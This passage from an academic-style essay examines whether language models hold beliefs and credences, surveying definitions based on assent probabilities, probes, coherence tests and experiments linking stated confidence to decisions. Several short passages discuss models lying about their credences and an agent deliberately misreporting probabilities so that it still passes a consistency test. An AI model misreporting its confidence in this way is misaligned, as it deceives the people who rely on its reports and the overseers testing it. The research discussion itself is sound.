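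In the postscripts, Lewis suggests that when several interpretations tie for best, we can ascribe only the beliefs on which they agree. If one gives a farmer a credence of 0.5 in a good harvest and another gives 0.8, the farmer has no precise credence, but does regard a good harvest as at least as likely as a failure.

Content can also depend on facts outside the believer. Lewis discusses Pierre, who has heard of London only under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. If people had used that name for Bristol, Pierre's brain could have been the same, but his belief would have been about Bristol. Lewis replies that the state that governs Pierre's behaviour is the same in both cases, and concerns the city he has heard of as "Londres". Ruth Millikan and others raise the related problem that what a state represents may depend on what evolution or learning selected it to do, which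 its present causes and effects may not reveal. Functionalists can answer by including past causes in the role, though the definition then covers more than how the state works now.

### Four criteria from the role

Each of the three relations suggests a test. If evidence produces beliefs, a belief should respond to evidence and weaken when the evidence counts against it. If beliefs combine in inference, a change in one should lead to changes in others. For example, someone who learns that a meeting has moved to Tuesday should stop expecting to be free on Tuesday. If beliefs and desires produce action, changing a system's beliefs while its desires stay the same should change what it does.

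A fourth criterion is persistence, because evidence and action often come at different times. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it to their daughter during a video about molluscs. Some state must last from the reading to the remark. The state should also survive changes unrelated to snails, such as a differently worded question, because otherwise something other than evidence would control it.

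Functionalists who accept all three relations treat the first three criteria as part of what belief is. Persistence follows whenever a belief connects past evidence with later action. The other positions treat these criteria differently.

| Criterion | Interpretationism | Dispositionalism | Representationalism | Primitivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to evidence | Part of belief for Lewis, through charity | Evidence only | Part of belief for Dretske, through the function of tracking the world | Evidence only |
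| Inferential integration | Part of the overall pattern | Part of belief | Part of belief for Fodor | Evidence only |
| Guidance of action | Part of the overall pattern | Part of belief | Part of belief for Fodor, as readiness for use in planning | Evidence only |
| Persistence | Part of the overall pattern | Part of belief, as a lasting disposition | Part of belief where it requires storage | Evidence only |

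Dispositionalists treat sensitivity to evidence differently from the other criteria because they define a belief by its effects, not its causes. They can agree that evidence usually produces beliefs, but a state caused by a blow to the head would still be a belief if it had the right effects. For interpretationists, a single belief can fail any of the criteria as long as the whole pattern of behaviour still makes sense.

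If a state fails a test because it never affects what its owner does, a dispositionalist has a strong reason to deny that it is a belief. A primitivist can count the failure as evidence against belief and still conclude, as with the monk, that other evidence outweighs it.

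## Definitions of belief proposed for language models

The role of belief is usually described in terms of perception, desire and bodily movement, and it isn't obvious that a language model has any of these. Several authors have therefore proposed definitions based on what we can observe in a model, mainly its token probabilities, activations and the text it writes.

### Credence as the tendency to answer yes

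Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence by how readily a model assents. We ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the continuations that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more". Call this total as(*p*), and the corresponding total for dissent ds(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

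"Coherence, Credence and Belief in Neural Networks" calls this link between answers and credence the Minimal Assent Connection. The rule leaves out answers that neither assent nor dissent, which is why it gave the clinic's model a credence of 0.94. The paper suggests a practical approximation that counts only "yes" and "no".

Suppose we ask a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. "Yes" has a probability of 0.63, other ways of assenting 0.09, "no" 0.06, other ways of dissenting 0.02, and evasive answers the remaining 0.20. The model's credence is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. The approximation, which uses only "yes" and "no", gives 0.63/0.69, about 0.91.

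Now suppose we ask whether it is the case that David Fincher is the director of *Fight Club*. The proposition is the same, but if assent now has a total probability of 0.60 and dissent 0.20, the formula gives 0.75. Real models' token probabilities also shift with wording. Keeling and Street call this formula the "normalised bridge principle" and rejected it partly because any choice between equivalent wordings is arbitrary.

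Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the model is incoherent. They treat negation this way. Their definition doesn't require as(not-*p*) to equal ds(*p*), because they regard that as a demand of rationality and not as part of what credence is. But a negation is a different proposition, and a believer can have incoherent credences in two propositions. In the *Fight Club* case, the definition gives two numbers for one proposition, so it doesn't determine the credence. We could average over wordings, but we would need a list of them and a reason for weighting them equally. We could also treat sentences as the objects of belief, in which case 0.90 and 0.75 would be incoherent credences in equivalent sentences.

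Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedges such as "possibly" out of the formula. A model's hedges ought to match its credence, and we couldn't check whether they do if we had used the hedges to calculate the credence. This reason is sensible, but omitting hedges leaves the formula with very little evidence when a model hedges most of its answers.

The formula gives the strength of a belief only if the model has beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues argue separately about when it does. They hold that a false belief is defective, while other states that represent the world can be inaccurate without being defective. For example, someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not. Pre-training adjusts a network's states only to predict text, so a state that misrepresents the world is not defective if it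 predicts the text well. They conclude that a model with only pre-training has no beliefs, even if it represents the world accurately. Truth can become part of the states' purpose if the model is fine-tuned to answer truthfully, trained on text selected for its truth, or given a camera.

Suppose two developers train identical networks on the same text, which one chose because it was true and the other because it was cheap. The networks end up with the same parameters and give the same answers, but this argument implies that only the first has a claim to beliefs. Anyone who defines belief by the role a state currently plays will find this hard to accept. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reward what they think is true rather than what is true.

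Lying is a more serious problem for the definition. If a model believes *p* but has learned to deny it, the formula gives it a credence near 0 in *p*. Hofweber and colleagues accept this and say they are defining only "revealed belief". We can't use their definition to determine whether the model at the kidney clinic reported its credence sincerely, because it defines belief only by what the model is disposed to answer.

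### Four standards for an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief in the activations instead. On their account, a model's credence is the value we decode from an internal representation, for instance with a probe, provided that the representation does well enough on four standards:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
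- Coherence: the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and don't depend on wording.
- Uniformity: the same decoding scheme works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

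Suppose a network has only two activations, *x* and *y*. When it processes statements about cities, *x* is high for true statements and low for false ones. When it processes statements about plants, *x* varies at random and *y* separates true from false. Uniformity fails here because a probe that reads *x* would classify every statement about cities correctly but do no better than guessing on plants. Uniformity would also fail if *x* separated true from false in both subjects but was high for true statements about cities and low for true statements about plants, because the same probe would then misclassify every statement about plants.

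We need uniformity because we want to know what a model believes about questions we can't answer. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples are whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct and whether most people would benefit from multivitamins. We can't train a probe on the correct answers to such questions, so we have to reuse a decoding scheme from subjects like cities, where we know the answers. If we could choose between a scheme and its reverse separately for each of ten subjects, we could read the same activations in 1,024 ways. Known answers would settle the choice only in the subjects where we had them. If we could choose separately for every question, we could read any set of answers into the network, as in the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues.

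The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found different directions for truth even for statements about cities and the negations of those statements. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes for more complex sentences work better in later layers. A method that predicted which layer to read for each sentence could still be uniform, so the uniformity of a representation depends partly on our methods.

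None of the standards is sufficient alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy, but the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. Many properties other than truth satisfy coherence, which is why contrast-consistent search fails. A scheme that decodes whether a statement is about the past could be perfectly uniform without tracking truth. Use isn't enough because a model also uses representations that aren't beliefs, such as its representation of "people" as plural when it writes "are" instead of "is".

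Together, the standards exclude far more, but a representation other than belief may still meet them all. Suppose a network represents whether scientists accept a statement and uses this to answer questions. This representation would match the truth on settled questions, which are the only ones we can use to test accuracy. It would also be roughly coherent, could be uniform, and would affect the answers. We could distinguish it from belief only by finding cases where the model treats a statement as true although scientists reject it. Herrmann and Levinstein also don't say how to weigh the standards against one another, so two people could agree on all the measurements but disagree about which of two representations is the belief.

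Another difficulty with requiring uniformity is that it serves our convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject and still act on it successfully. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. It therefore seems better to treat uniformity as a condition for reading a model's beliefs than as part of what beliefs are.

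### Whether talk of a model's confidence is literal

Keeling and Street make three claims about attributing confidence to models, but they don't offer a definition of belief. Their first claim is that researchers mean these attributions literally. They argue that "the model is 75% confident" isn't just shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence in propositions about films and medicine as well as about which token comes next. They also argue that researchers want more than useful numbers that match observed frequencies. A model that imitated a well-calibrated person would provide those numbers, but researchers who want honest models say that isn't good enough.

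Their second claim is that credences in language models are plausible but unproven. They mean states of the same kind as human credences, which cause behaviour together with utilities. They think the best argument for such states is that they might explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment by writing commands such as "move left", and then describe the layout. Credences about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. A model's report that it has credences is weak evidence, since training rewards it for writing what people write.

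The third claim is that the usual measurements may be wrong even if the credences exist. Besides the problems with wording and temperature, Keeling and Street point to the sampling method. An operator can restrict sampling to the few most probable tokens, which makes a model give almost the same answer every time, however uncertain it is.

Researchers could accept the last two claims and give up the literal reading. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs". Roughly, a system quasi-believes *p* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. This lets researchers discuss what a model quasi-believes without settling whether it has a mind. But it doesn't settle whether the model can be sincere, which was why researchers wanted more than useful numbers.

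### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Interpretationists think that suitable behaviour is enough for real belief. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. A credence is then a number in the hypothesis that predicts best. Smolin and Wilder test for credences by inferring a single number for each case from some of a model's answers and checking whether it predicts the others. It predicts them well for the most capable models, but they note that a sceptic could accept this result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

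Predicting a model's behavior requires attributing desires to it as well as beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman suppose a model wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. If such a model believes that one record player costs $50 and a similar one costs $75, we can predict that it will recommend the $50 one to someone who wants to save money.

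In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They examine several theories of what makes a state represent something, including theories based on the information it carries, its causes, or the function it has acquired. Evidence of representations and dispositions together would make a stronger case for belief than behaviour alone, because it would also address a representationalist's doubts.

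Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue even more directly that models have beliefs. They start from ordinary descriptions of what models do, such as answering questions, and argue that these imply a full range of mental states. On their view, answering a question shows knowledge, and whatever knows something also believes it. Hofweber and colleagues consider a similar argument from knowledge and find it too simple. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a dictionary doesn't answer questions, but sceptics dispute that a model answers them in the sense that requires knowledge.

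Simple devices like the thermostat are a problem for interpretationism too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires. It distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for having beliefs and desires, from supplemented interpretationism, which adds background conditions. Those conditions might exclude a thermometer, but a condition on internal structure would make the view more like functionalism. There is also not always a single hypothesis that predicts best, as the example of the two farmers, Ruth and Sam, showed.

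### Sceptical arguments

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. He argues that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer this argument with their comparison to natural selection. Their reply doesn't address the objection from Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a pre-trained model may track truth but deny that tracking it to make predictions amounts to belief.

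Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "yes" hasn't assented to anything, so the Minimal Assent Connection gives no grounds for attributing a belief to it. The argument is less of a problem for a definition based on activations, because an internal state might represent the world even if the text doesn't mean anything.

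Beckmann and Butlin describe evidence of something like intention in Anthropic's model Claude. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a pattern of activations for "rabbit" appeared before it began the line and steered the line towards that word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this finding, because a plan to write a word isn't clearly an intention to mean something by it.

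### Understanding as resistance to Dutch books

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) defines understanding in terms of coherence. On this definition, a model understands a vocabulary to degree (*k*, ε) if no bettor who combines bets on at most *k* related propositions can be sure of winning more than ε per unit staked. A fixed list of inference rules determines which propositions are related. The bettor may also bet on one proposition under several wordings that the tester has declared equivalent. Limiting the bettor to *k* propositions makes the test practical, because checking full coherence takes too much computation when there are many propositions.

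The credences are normalised probabilities of an affirmative answer, much like those of the Minimal Assent Connection. In the *Fight Club* example, a bettor could buy half a share at 0.75 under one wording and sell it at 0.90 under the other, for a guaranteed profit of 0.075. The new definition therefore treats the dependence on wording as a failure of understanding.

The definition is based on the idea that the meaning of an expression lies in the inferences it supports. Part of understanding "higher than" is accepting that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. Dragonevskiy measured this for individual relations with bets on negations and paraphrases. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the median guaranteed profit was 0.000 for statements about capital cities and 0.428 for statements about which mountain is higher. By this definition, the model understands "capital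 of" but not "higher than".

A model that gave a probability of 0.5 to every claim that one mountain is higher than another would pass a coherence test perfectly, and so would a consistent believer in a flat Earth. Dragonevskiy mentions both cases and describes coherence as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. The definition therefore still faces the problem of underdetermination. It may not even capture understanding, since someone could give every such claim 0.5 without knowing what "higher" means.

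The same problem arose when Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model to answer factual questions correctly and also penalised it for guaranteed losses. In two of the four runs, the model's credences became coherent but stopped matching the facts. Some of the failures had credences of 0.5 throughout, and others had extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy on statements of known truth prevented this in eight of ten new runs, so the credences stayed accurate because the experimenter supplied correct answers, not because they were coherent. The median guaranteed profit from negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only on the factual questions, and accuracy on new facts was about the same.

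### What holds the belief

All these definitions require a believer. Suppose one model plays two detectives, Ines and Marek, who are investigating an anonymous letter that either the butler or the cook wrote. The model gives the butler a probability of 0.8 and the cook 0.2 when it plays Ines, but 0.3 and 0.7 when it plays Marek. Each detective's probabilities are coherent. With a threshold of 0.65 for full belief, Ines believes that the butler wrote the letter and Marek believes that the cook did, so their beliefs contradict each other.

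If a single believer holds all four credences, it gives the butler 0.8 in one answer and the cook 0.7 in another. A bookmaker can sell it a $1 bet on each at those prices, collect $1.50 and pay out $1. If each detective is a separate believer, none of them is incoherent. The same is true of the stock test if its 14 sessions involved 14 believers. We therefore can't use coherence to determine how many believers there are. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from fairly simple and coherent beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely.

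Pre-training can produce such divisions even when no one asks the model to play a role. Dragonevskiy considers two authors who write equal amounts of text and tend to use different styles. The first always asserts a claim and the second always denies it. If the first author writes 80% of the text in one style and the second writes 80% of the text in the other, a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. More data wouldn't change this. Each number is correct as a prediction about the author, but a bettor who buys at 0.2 and sells at 0.8 gains 0.6 on every share.

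The weights, the main parameters fixed in training, are the most obvious candidate for the believer. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects this candidate because a model in this sense is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California in turn, and one chip may process many conversations at once.

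Chalmers prefers the thread of a conversation, which continues even if the service switches models. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model receives the transcript but not the activations. If another model took over Claude's rhyme after the words "His hunger", it would have to form its own plan and might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". They therefore prefer what they call a virtual instance, which is one model in one conversation. When the same model moves to another server, it reprocesses the transcript and recreates almost the same activations, so the plan survives.

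But a single conversation can also contain more than one character. Chalmers has received emails from people who believe that long conversations with a model have brought out a conscious being, which he calls Aura. Beckmann and Butlin led the open model Qwen 3 32B to adopt this character, then altered its stored activations from earlier replies without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a language model with the altered ones. The character therefore depends partly on internal states that persist from one reply to the next.

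Beckmann and Butlin suggest two ways in which a character could be the believer. It might exist only while one conversation stays in that character, or it might be the mechanism in the model that produces the character in every conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also defends the view that characters have beliefs, using Dennett's argument that they are real patterns in behaviour. An opponent can reply that a change of character is only a change of personality. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, had a very different personality after an iron rod passed through his brain, but we still regard him as one person. Similarly, a new character in a conversation keeps access to everything that came before. Beckmann and Butlin think neither version of the character view is easy to dismiss, and they don't choose between them.

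Probes could help decide particular cases. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction encoding whether a claim was true depended on the model's current character. They also cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that models' representations of truth stayed largely the same when they played historical figures convincingly, but changed more when fine-tuning made a model broadly malicious. If the activations represent "the butler wrote the letter" in the same way whichever detective is speaking, the model is probably acting out two opinions that it doesn't hold. If both the representation and the model's later inferences change with the detective, the case for two believers is stronger.

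## Guidance of action as a test of belief

We couldn't work out the clinic model's credence from the bet it refused, because the refusal also depended on the model's utilities. Checking a proposed credence is easier because we can do it without knowing those utilities. Suppose the model writes 30% for each of two patients. If its credence really is 0.3 in both cases, it has the same reason to test one patient as the other, whatever utilities it assigns to missed cases and needless tests. If it regularly treats such patients differently, and the difference correlates with who is ill, that is evidence against the 30%.

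Yamin and colleagues turn this idea into two conditions on a model's stated probabilities and choices. They present the conditions as a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use its beliefs. Checking the conditions requires only the model's outputs and the true diagnoses.

### Two conditions on a near-rational agent

An agent that strictly maximised expected utility would, ties aside, always do the same thing at the same credence. Language models are less regular, so Yamin and colleagues consider a wider class of agents, which choose a mix of actions. The agent gives each action *a* a probability q(a), and picks the mix that maximises

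q(a₁)·EU(a₁) + … + q(aₙ)·EU(aₙ) − C(q)

Here EU is expected utility calculated from the agent's own credences, and C is a penalty that depends only on the mix. C must be strictly convex, meaning that a blend of two different mixes has a lower penalty than the average of their two penalties, so there is a single best mix at each credence. With one common choice of C, an agent with two options takes the better one 73% of the time if it is better by one unit of utility, and 88% if it is better by two. Another choice of C keeps the agent close to a default policy. Fine-tuning often works this way, rewarding a model for good answers and penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

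The patient's record affects such an agent's choice only through the agent's credence that the patient is ill. If the agent has the same credence for two patients, it chooses each action with the same probability for both, and any difference in their treatment is due to chance. So once we know the credence, the action must carry no further information about whether the patient is ill, which is the first condition.

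Suppose the model writes 30% for 100 patients, 30 of whom turn out to be ill, and orders a test for 40 of them.

| Model's choice | Patients | Ill, if the condition holds | Ill, in a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 40 | 12 (30%) | 20 (50%) |
| No test | 60 | 18 (30%) | 10 (17%) |
| Total | 100 | 30 (30%) | 30 (30%) |

In the violation, the patients the model tests are three times as likely to be ill as the others, so the model's choices depend on something about them that the 30% leaves out. Comparing the 30% with the overall rate of illness wouldn't reveal this, because the rate is 30% in both cases. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for agents who weigh gains, losses and probabilities as prospect theory describes, so risk aversion of that kind can't explain a violation.

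The second condition is that choices shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. If the model can only order a test or not, it must not order fewer tests for patients to whom it gives higher probabilities. If it has more options, such as diagnosing the disease, ruling it out or deferring, it may reasonably defer most often when the stated probability is in the middle of the range.

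Yamin and colleagues give each action a number for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. Let the number be 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. Suppose that when the model states a probability of 10%, it chooses these actions 5%, 15% and 80% of the time, so the average is 0.125. At 40% the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, and the average is 0.45. At 80% they are 85%, 10% and 5%, and the average is 0.9. The average rises with the stated probability, so the model passes, even though its rate of deferral rises and then falls. Since we don't know the model's values, the researchers look for any set of numbers that makes the average rise, and the model fails only if there is none.

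Their main theorem is that the two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient. If a model's choices meet both, some near-rational agent that holds the stated probabilities as its credences would produce exactly the same pattern of statements, actions and outcomes. If either condition fails, no such agent would. (For this result the cost need only be convex, not strictly so.)

### What a pass or a failure shows

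The model's utilities may depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the record. Without this restriction, no behaviour could fail the test, because we could explain any choice, regardless of the model's credences, by giving a utility of 1 to whatever the model did for that patient and 0 to everything else.

The restriction means that an honest agent can fail the test. For example, a doctor might test older patients more readily because treatment helps them more, while her credences for older patients are a little too low. Among patients to whom she assigns a 30% chance of disease, those she tests will be ill more often than those she doesn't, even though 30% is what she believes. Yamin and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that no observation can separate preferences that happen to track the disease from beliefs about it, so they count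 whatever tracks the disease as belief.

Yamin and colleagues compare a pass to a failed attempt to falsify the stated probability, and they concede that a sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose and still pass. For example, a model that always wrote half its credence would pass. It would still have the same credence for all patients with the same stated probability, and its choices would still shift in the right direction, so we would only attribute the wrong utilities to it. Since the test allows any utilities, even a model that always wrote 1 minus its credence would pass, unless we assumed that it would rather diagnose the disease in ill people than in healthy ones. The test can therefore show that a stated probability contains the information behind a choice, but not that the number is on the right scale, so the problem of rival credences and utilities remains.

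A model that orders a medical test for every patient can't violate either condition, because its action never varies. The test of belief is therefore informative only about models whose choices differ from patient to patient.

### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models had to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the other two used probability models built by an expert in paediatrics. For each task, they drew 200 cases and repeated the questions five times, asking for the probability and the decision in separate sessions.

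All 16 combinations of model and task violated the first condition. Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies didn't help. To see how much the violations mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict whether each patient was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the action |
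|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

In half of the combinations, adding the action didn't clearly improve the prediction. For heart disease, however, it reduced the error by 10% to 22%, depending on the model.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models' actions reveal information that their stated probabilities do not. Noise in the stated probabilities could produce the same result. When they repeated the same question, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 that one patient is ill and 0.4 that another is, but happens to state 0.3 for both. It will order a test more often for the second patient, who is also more likely to be ill, so its actions add information even though its stated probabilities are honest but imprecise.

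On the second condition, nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction between every pair of neighbouring groups of patients. The results for six more were consistent with choices that never shifted the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

The study also tested the models for coherence. If half the patients like this one have high blood pressure, and the model gives a 50% probability of disease to those who do and 10% to those who don't, it should give 30% when it doesn't know the blood pressure. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a conventional statistical program did, and those that did well on the two conditions didn't necessarily do well on this test. We should expect this if coherence and the guidance of action are separate properties, since someone can act faithfully on incoherent credences, as Nora did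 when she bought both bets on the weather.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for noise from the start. Their single-number test treats each of a model's answers as an imperfect sign of a hidden number, the model's credence about the case.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model considered whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and assessed one of the players. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. The model gave 16 answers for each case, each in a separate session. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were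 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One was a plain decision, and the rest came in three framings with four versions each. For example, the model might have to act if the probability was at least 33.3%, consider a bet that wins two points or loses one, or treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, all of which call for action at the same probability.

A single hidden number could encode any set of answers if we could decode it however we liked. Smolin and Wilder therefore require the chance of each positive decision to rise smoothly with the hidden number, and the average stated probability to equal that number. They then infer the number from a model's probability judgements to predict its decisions, or from its decisions to predict its judgements.

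For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing more complicated relationships between the number and the answers, made no detectable difference.

After fitting their statistical model to two of the framings, Smolin and Wilder could also predict decisions in the third, and after fitting it to two domains, they could predict decisions in another. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the framing and the domain were new, but for weaker models they became considerably worse. In the best models, a single stated probability also gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This supports using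 stated probabilities as a measure of whatever guides these models' decisions.

Consistent answers don't have to come from a single internal state. Two good kidney specialists who have never met would predict each other's decisions well, because both respond correctly to the same records. A capable model might likewise work out each of the 16 answers separately and get consistent results because each is roughly right. That would also explain why predictability rises with capability.

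Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment helps separate the effect of the record from that of the model's own reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, without asking for a number. They then continued each passage five times with a request for a probability. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which passage the model had written. Answers that followed one passage predicted other answers after the same passage better than they predicted answers after a different one, but they still predicted the latter fairly well.

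These results suggest that two instances of a model can reason differently about the same patient and so have different credences. This complicates the results on diagnosis, because Yamin and colleagues took the probability from one session and the decision from another. If the two sessions reached different conclusions, the decision could contain information that the stated probability lacked, even if each instance reported its own credence correctly.

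The model could also reread its written reasoning. A passage that makes the patient sound healthy would lower every later estimate, even if the network kept no other record of its conclusion. To find out whether an internal state guides the decision, researchers have to change the state while keeping the text the same.

### Changing confidence inside the network

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) made such a change in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, and measured its confidence from the token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty of the questions did. The other features of the questions they measured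 predicted abstention no better than difficulty. But an unmeasured feature could still have affected both confidence and abstention.

For the intervention, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could alter. They selected 25 questions on which the model gave the best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 on which the gap was small. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a direction that should correspond to higher confidence. They then added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions.

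Without any intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest intervention towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The questions and the prompt were the same each time, so no feature of the text can explain the difference, as it could if the evidence were only a correlation.

It is less certain what the intervention changed. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But the model always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. Their measure of the shift in confidence is the change in the gap between these probabilities, so we would expect it to account for most of the effect.

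The direction has a similar problem, because the researchers chose the questions by the size of that gap. It may represent a general willingness to answer rather than confidence that a particular answer is right. In the first round, when the model couldn't abstain, its activations just before it answered predicted 58% of the variation in its token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in the confidence it later stated. A direction derived from those activations would be a better test, because a willingness to answer rather than abstain could hardly have shaped it.

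Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and less often on questions where it had been confident in the first round. But it didn't follow the instruction exactly. At a confidence of 80%, it would abstain about half the time even when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma hardly reacted to the thresholds until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and chose the one that worked best.

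### Bets and penalties

Other experiments found that models often act against their apparent credences. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) took questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured seven models' confidence in two ways, from stated probabilities and from token probabilities. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet at the odds implied by the site's forecast. Each model chose the side favoured by its confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side more than half the time.

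Most of the models could bet correctly. On a fair coin toss where the market probability of heads was 25% or 75%, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount. The choices on the real questions weren't random either, because each model usually chose the same side whether it was told to maximise money or the logarithm of money.

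However, the comparison is weakened by the fact that the models saw the site's forecast only when they placed the bet, and that forecast is evidence. A sensible forecaster with a credence of 0.6 who learns that many other people say 0.8 should move towards 0.8. If they move all the way, neither side of the bet is better, and their choice reveals nothing about their original credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson described this problem of interference. It could explain many mismatches, but not why some models chose the wrong side most of the time. A model that backed whichever outcome the site rated as more likely could show that pattern.

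In another of their experiments, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low. For some combinations of model and confidence measure, such as Mistral Small's stated confidence, confidence had practically no relationship to searching.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. If a model's confidence in its answer is *c*, the expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)λ, so answering is worthwhile only if *c* is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

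The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano had an average stated confidence of 51%. At that confidence and a penalty of 10, answering loses about 4.4 points on average. Its decisions agreed with the rule only 19% of the time, and the other nine models ranged from 12% to 62%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues instead applied the rule to the stated confidences, every model scored better on these questions. The stated confidences therefore contained useful information that the models did not use when deciding whether to answer.

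### Models, measures and tasks

These studies may disagree partly because of the models they tested. Pal and colleagues tested several small models from 2024, and Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models behave less consistently. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro bet perfectly on the coin and was still sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

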